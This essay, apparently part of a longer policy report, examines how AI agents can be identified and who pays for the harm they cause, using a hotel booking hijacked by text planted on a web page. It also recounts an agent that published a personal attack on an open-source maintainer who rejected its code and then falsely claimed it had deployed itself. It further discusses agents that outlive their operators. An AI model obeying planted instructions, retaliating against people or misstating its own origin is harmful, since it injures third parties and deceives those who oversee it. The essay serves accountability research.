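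Spending caps need less experimental support, because the loss can't exceed the total budget as long as the bank or booking site enforces it. But they limit only what the agent spends, so an agent could still hold twelve rooms without paying and lose the hotel a weekend's income, at no cost to Ana. A budget also can't limit the harm from sending Ana's medical details to a stranger, and revoking the agent's credential can't retrieve them. The only reliable protection is to keep the details away from an agent that doesn't need them.

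Withdrawing permission may not stop everything already under way, either. Helpers may still hold tokens of their own, and Zhou and Zhang point out that a message may still be in a queue after its approval has lapsed. Services therefore need to check permission again just before they act.

The defenders' reply is convincing for small purchases from a fixed budget. It is much weaker for private information and for actions that nobody can undo. For large purchases, its strength depends on whether people read what they approve, and OpenAI's figures don't show whether they do.

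### Testing the limits with real people

Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations consider both what an agent did during the test and what unauthorized effects it could still cause. An agent that behaved well for a week with unlimited access to Ana's bank account would have a good record, but it could still make payments she hadn't authorized.

In a convincing trial, researchers would give agents real errands, small budgets and invented personal records, and pay outsiders to attack them, with freedom to adapt to each defence. They could randomly assign users to agents with broad access, agents with narrow scopes and a total cap, or agents that also need fresh approval for large actions. They would then compare how much money was lost, how many records leaked and how many legitimate errands failed in each group.

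The trial should last for months, with harmful requests appearing rarely among ordinary ones, because people who expect frequent tricks will read more carefully than people who seldom see one. If users still refused most harmful requests at the end, and the limits kept losses small without making the agents useless, the defenders would have a strong case. If users approved nearly everything, or asked for the limits to be removed so that the agents could finish their errands, the critics would be right that a signature is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

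## Does identifying an agent make someone answer for it?

Suppose Ana's assistant reads planted text on a web page and reserves ten of the hotel's twelve rooms for the same two nights. The hotel doesn't ask for deposits, so the assistant pays nothing. The owner turns other guests away, nobody arrives, and he loses ten bookings at €220 each, or €2,200. Every request carried a valid signature, an instance identifier and a token in Ana's name, so he knows which agent made the reservations, but he may never recover the money.

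Many proposals assume that if people can trace an agent, someone will answer for it. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) reports that GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance and others are building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval, and his headline leaves governing agents to the identity industry. Critics think this neglects the harder work of creating rules that hold someone responsible. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* points out that contract law, duties of loyalty and professional licensing took centuries to develop, and all of them exist because people who act for others don't always serve them well, while agents have only some unfinished protocols. On this view, tracing an agent helps whoever was harmed only if a rule assigns the loss to somebody who can pay it.

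### Six steps from a loss to a payment

| Step | In the booking | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the harm | The owner finds ten empty rooms on Friday night | His own records |
| Find the instance | One copy of the travel assistant made all ten reservations | A signature or identifier |
| Link it to an operator and a principal | The start-up ran it, for Ana | A registry or the start-up's records |
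| Prove what the principal authorized | Ana wanted one room | A token or mandate, and logs |
| Apply a liability rule | Ana, the start-up, the model's developer or the hotel bears the loss | Law or a contract |
| Collect | Somebody pays €2,200 | Savings, a deposit or insurance |

Identifiers and credentials can show which instance, company and user were involved, and provide some evidence of what Ana allowed. They don't determine who should pay or ensure that anyone gets paid.

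If *p*ᵢ is the chance that step *i* succeeds once the earlier steps have, the owner can expect to recover on average

€2,200 × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆,

before his costs. If every step works 90% of the time, he recovers 53% of his loss. But suppose the start-up is nearly bankrupt and the chance of collecting is only 10%. He then recovers 5.9%, and making the identification of the instance, the start-up and Ana certain would raise this only to 7.3%. Better identification is worth most where the other steps already work, as in a card network whose rules settle who bears a disputed charge.

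### Who is bound when software makes the deal

The law has fewer gaps here than people often assume. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. If the hotel were in California, Ana could not get out of the reservations merely by saying she had never seen them. The act lets a person undo some mistakes she makes while dealing with another party's software, but that rule is a poor fit when her own software makes the mistake.

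The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It attributes a system's actions to whoever the parties agreed on or, if they didn't agree on anyone, to the person who uses the system. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. For example, if an agent booked ten rooms for one traveller, the hotel might well be unable to rely on the booking. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

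Portuguese law would probably govern a booking in Porto. Since 2004 it has applied ordinary contract rules to deals that computers make without human involvement. It treats a programming error like a person's mistaken reason for agreeing, and a malfunction like a person's mistake in stating what they wanted. A party that should have noticed the error can't hold the other side to the contract. Planted text doesn't clearly fit either category, because the assistant's program was running as its makers had written it. A court would have to decide whether following a stranger's instructions counts as a defect.

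Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's exchange, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favor. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. That is harder with Ana's assistant, because nobody wrote down in advance how it would respond to the hotel.

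The best-known case about an AI system's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but Air Canada refused to pay it. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

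The agent in that case was easy to identify because it was on the airline's own website. Moffatt won because he had a screenshot of the conversation, an existing rule on careless statements covered his loss, and the company could pay. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a company's own chatbot, so it offers little guidance on who pays when a customer's AI assistant harms a hotel.

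### Whether agency law fits software

The law has much older rules for people who act on behalf of others. If a human travel agent exceeds Ana's instructions, Ana may still be bound if something she did led the hotel to reasonably believe the agent had her permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If she isn't bound, US law generally lets the hotel bring a claim against the travel agent for implying he had permission when he didn't.

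When the agent is software, there is nobody in the travel agent's position to sue. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it. Either Ana or the hotel pays, unless a court treats the start-up as if it were the travel agent.

A credential can strengthen or weaken the case for holding Ana responsible. If the hotel's system receives only a token for "make a booking", the hotel's owner can argue that he reasonably believed Ana had permitted ten reservations. If it receives a signed mandate for one room at up to €240, he can't easily claim to have been misled. Better credentials therefore protect Ana as well as the hotel, and they may shift losses onto businesses that didn't read them.

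In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who also worked with Chan on identifiers, instead uses agency law to describe what can go wrong when an agent knows more than its principal, has wide discretion, serves someone else's interests or delegates its work. He doubts that the usual remedies will carry over to AI agents, because it isn't clear what pay or the threat of punishment would mean for software, and a person can't monitor thousands of decisions a minute. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging conduct by objective standards such as reasonable care, since programs have no intentions that a court could examine. They would hold the people and companies that design and use the programs responsible.

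That approach seems more useful to the hotel. Its owner needs to know whether a careful travel start-up would have let one customer's assistant reserve ten rooms, which doesn't require a theory of what Ana's assistant is.

### What the EU's disclosure duty covers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Staufer and colleagues' findings on disclosure date from before the duty began.

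If the owner answers enquiries himself, the start-up has to make sure he knows he is talking to software. If his own agent answers, no person is in the conversation, and it is doubtful that the duty applies. Either way, the disclosure is only about what the visitor is, so the start-up can comply without naming Ana. Any fine would go to the state, so the hotel would still be €2,200 short after a successful prosecution.

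### Proposals to make developers pay

American legislators have proposed rules for the companies that build AI models. The most closely watched proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would introduce safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for developers of the most advanced models, and would leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

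The liability clause would give the hotel someone to sue who probably has money. The owner would still have to show that the model had acted in a way its developer didn't intend, even though the start-up's instructions or Ana's might have caused the reservations. He would need to know which model the assistant was running and have a record of what it had read.

Two other proposals have similar aims. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Private parties and federal and state attorneys general could sue over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

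Product liability may not help much with empty hotel rooms, because it has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damaged belongings or lost personal data. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025.

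### Records of who asked for what

All these rules depend on evidence. The hotel's own log would show ten reservations from the assistant, but not that Ana had asked for one room or that instructions on a web page had led the assistant to book nine more.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the IETF, propose that each participant keep its own records in a common format. All the records from one task would carry the same trace identifier, and each would point to the event that led to it. The draft has four types:

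| Record | What it captures | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user asked for, approved or refused | Ana asks for one room, up to €240 |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and its limits | The assistant lets a helper book one room |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, and who made it | Ana raises her limit to €260 at 14:05 |
| Action | What happened at the system where the action took effect | The helper reserves ten rooms at 14:10 |

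An investigator could follow the pointers from the tenth reservation back to Ana's request and see that one room had become ten somewhere in between. By reading the permission records in order, the investigator could also find out what the helper was allowed to do at 14:10.

A log that the start-up keeps about its own assistant is weak evidence, because the start-up can rewrite it after the hotel complains. A simple defence is to link each entry to the one before it. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record and H is a hash function, the log stores

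*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Changing record 3 changes *h*₃ and every later value. The start-up could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a copy of a recent value. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would keep that copy in a transparency log, an independent service that only ever adds entries and returns a signed receipt for each one. If the start-up registered Ana's request at 14:00, it can't replace it on Monday with one for ten rooms.

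The draft combines receipts with attestation because they prove different things. Attestation shows what software produced a record and how that software was configured. A receipt shows that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. If the start-up registered a false record at 14:00, the receipt proves only that the false record existed by the time of the booking.

### Who can leave things out

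A party can easily leave out a record, even if registered records are difficult to alter. The proposed design deals with omissions by comparing different parties' records. If the hotel's record of the tenth reservation points to a request that the start-up can't produce, the gap is itself evidence. The hotel's system also records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the assistant reported. Neither party has to trust the other's log, but the owner's records need checking too because he has his own reasons to exaggerate.

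Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened on its side, or if all the operators in a chain collude. It also depends on everyone using compatible methods. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal in May, asked for guidance on how to maintain a chain of delegation when one link uses cookies or a shared key instead of OAuth. An assistant that fills in a hotel's booking form through Ana's browser is one such link.

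Detailed records would also expose a lot about Ana. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere, but the receipt still reveals when an interaction took place. A shared trace identifier also lets companies connect her activities. A company could replace the chain with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key. This would keep the hotel from learning about Ana, but the owner could then trace the reservations to her only if the start-up cooperated.

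Standards for tracing agents' delegation and interactions are at a very early stage. In May, Mirja Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but the session took place at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of specific technical solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for debating the group's scope and charter. Engineers were therefore still discussing which problem to solve months after companies had begun letting agents make payments.

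### An agent with a name and a hidden operator

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the project, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. Shambaugh describes the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog.

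Anyone could identify this agent. It had a stable name, a website and a public history of activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. Shambaugh used that history to show that it had worked around the clock for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. None of this identified the agent's owner. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls the agent untraceable and asks for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, which platforms would have to enforce.

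The operator came forward later that month but stayed anonymous, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. They called the project a social experiment. They said the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

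Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He can't be more certain because the only activity logs are of what the agent did on GitHub. The instructions that the operator published might be incomplete or invented. Records registered with an independent party at the time could have settled whether anybody had approved the post.

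"Untraceable" may be too strong, since a court order to GitHub might have produced an email or network address. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them. But legal action costs far more than most victims would spend over a blog post, and it could have turned up only a rented server and a disposable email account.

Finding the people behind an agent doesn't guarantee redress either. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who were using its agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation, closed the accounts and concluded with high confidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic could trace the operation because the agent ran on its models, which gave it the sort of overview Rathbun's operator had taken care to prevent. The victims learned who had probably attacked them but had little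 prospect of collecting damages from a foreign government.

### Borders, shared fault and empty accounts

An ordinary dispute can also be hard to pursue across a border. If Ana lives in Spain, the owner can use the EU's simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, which doesn't require a lawyer. If the start-up is in a country whose courts don't readily enforce Portuguese judgments, he may have to sue there, which would cost well over €2,200. He then couldn't afford to pursue the company, even with its name verified.

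Several parties may share the fault. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the loss to the start-up for failing to limit reservations, 20% to the model's developer and 30% to the unknown person who planted the text. If each pays only its own share, the hotel can recover at most €1,540, and only €440 if the start-up is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the hotel could collect the whole €2,200 from the developer, which would then have to seek the others' shares from them.

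The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, takes the second approach in a model bill. Developers, distributors and the companies that deploy a model could all be jointly liable, and would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill would cancel contracts that shift an advanced developer's liability onto its business customers. This protects victims, but the richest defendant may pay for other people's mistakes, and good records matter even more because the defendants will argue over their shares. A second bill from the institute would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of carelessness, including foreseeable catastrophes within five years of releasing a model's weights. That bill wouldn't apply to the ten empty hotel rooms, because the harm isn't catastrophic.

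Liability also deters less when a defendant can't pay for the harm it causes, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a start-up owns €50,000 and its agents have a 2% chance each year of causing €2 million of damage. A safeguard that costs €10,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%, so it is worth buying because it would prevent €20,000 of expected harm. But the start-up can never lose more than its €50,000, so the safeguard saves it only €500 a year. It will therefore not buy the safeguard, even if everyone knows who runs the agents and the law holds it fully liable.

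### Deposits, insurance and operator liability

There are three main ways to make sure that money is available:

| Remedy | Whom the hotel must identify | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Nobody | The money is there before the harm | Covers only what the agent locked up |
| Insurance | The insured company | Spreads rare losses over many customers | Insurers may exclude losses that strike everyone at once |
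| Operator liability | The operator | Gives the company that sets an agent's limits a reason to be careful | Fails if the operator is broke or out of reach |

Suppose the start-up handles 100,000 bookings a year, each stays open for a week, and one in 2,000 causes a loss of €220. Its expected losses are €11,000 a year. An insurer that added 50% for costs and profit would charge €16,500, or about 17 cents a booking. A €220 deposit on every open booking would lock up around €423,000. If that money costs 5% a year, the start-up would pay €21,000 to hold the deposits and lose another €11,000 from them, nearly twice the price of insurance.

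Deposits work better than insurance when many bookings fail at once. If a faulty update ruined every open booking in one week, the deposits would cover the whole €423,000. An insurer would face 38 years of expected claims, and would probably have capped its exposure. Insurers have reason to worry about such failures, since thousands of agents can share one model. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some insurers have chosen to cover AI instead. Armilla began selling cover for failures of AI tools in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

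Insurance also changes what needs to be identified. The insurer has to know which company it covers, which versions of the software cause claims and how often, but it has less need to know who Ana is. An operator that is liable by default and insured could compensate the hotel first, then use its own records to decide whether to recover anything from her. For routine bookings, this seems a better use of identity than sending hotels every customer's name.

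Hadfield and colleagues compare their proposed identifiers for agents to number plates, but a plate helps an injured pedestrian mainly because of the rules around it. EU countries require drivers to have insurance, and each country has a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Very little insurance or compensation of this kind exists for agents. A similar fund, paid for by a small charge on operators, could have compensated a victim like Shambaugh without anyone finding Rathbun's operator, although careful operators would be paying for harm caused by careless ones.

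### Agents with nobody behind them

The agent MJ Rathbun once falsely wrote that it had deployed itself, but an agent could outlast the person who started it. Suppose someone gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, lets it earn money by reselling hotel bookings, and dies. The agent keeps paying for its own server. A rule that attributes its actions to "the person who uses the system" would then have no one to attribute them to.

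The dead owner's estate might be liable for a while, if a court could find it. A legislature could make the last known controller responsible until that person shut the agent down or handed it over. This would discourage people from abandoning agents, but it wouldn't help when nobody had registered a controller. The hosting company could switch the agent off after a complaint, which would stop further harm but not compensate anyone for harm already done. The A-corp proposal would let a court seize money held through a registered entity, but an agent that someone had deliberately set loose probably wouldn't have one.

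That leaves only what the agent has put up in advance. The hotel's owner can require full payment before he holds a room and refuse more than one reservation at a time. If he had done both with Ana's assistant, the planted text could not have left him with ten unpaid rooms, and he would have had no reason to look for her.
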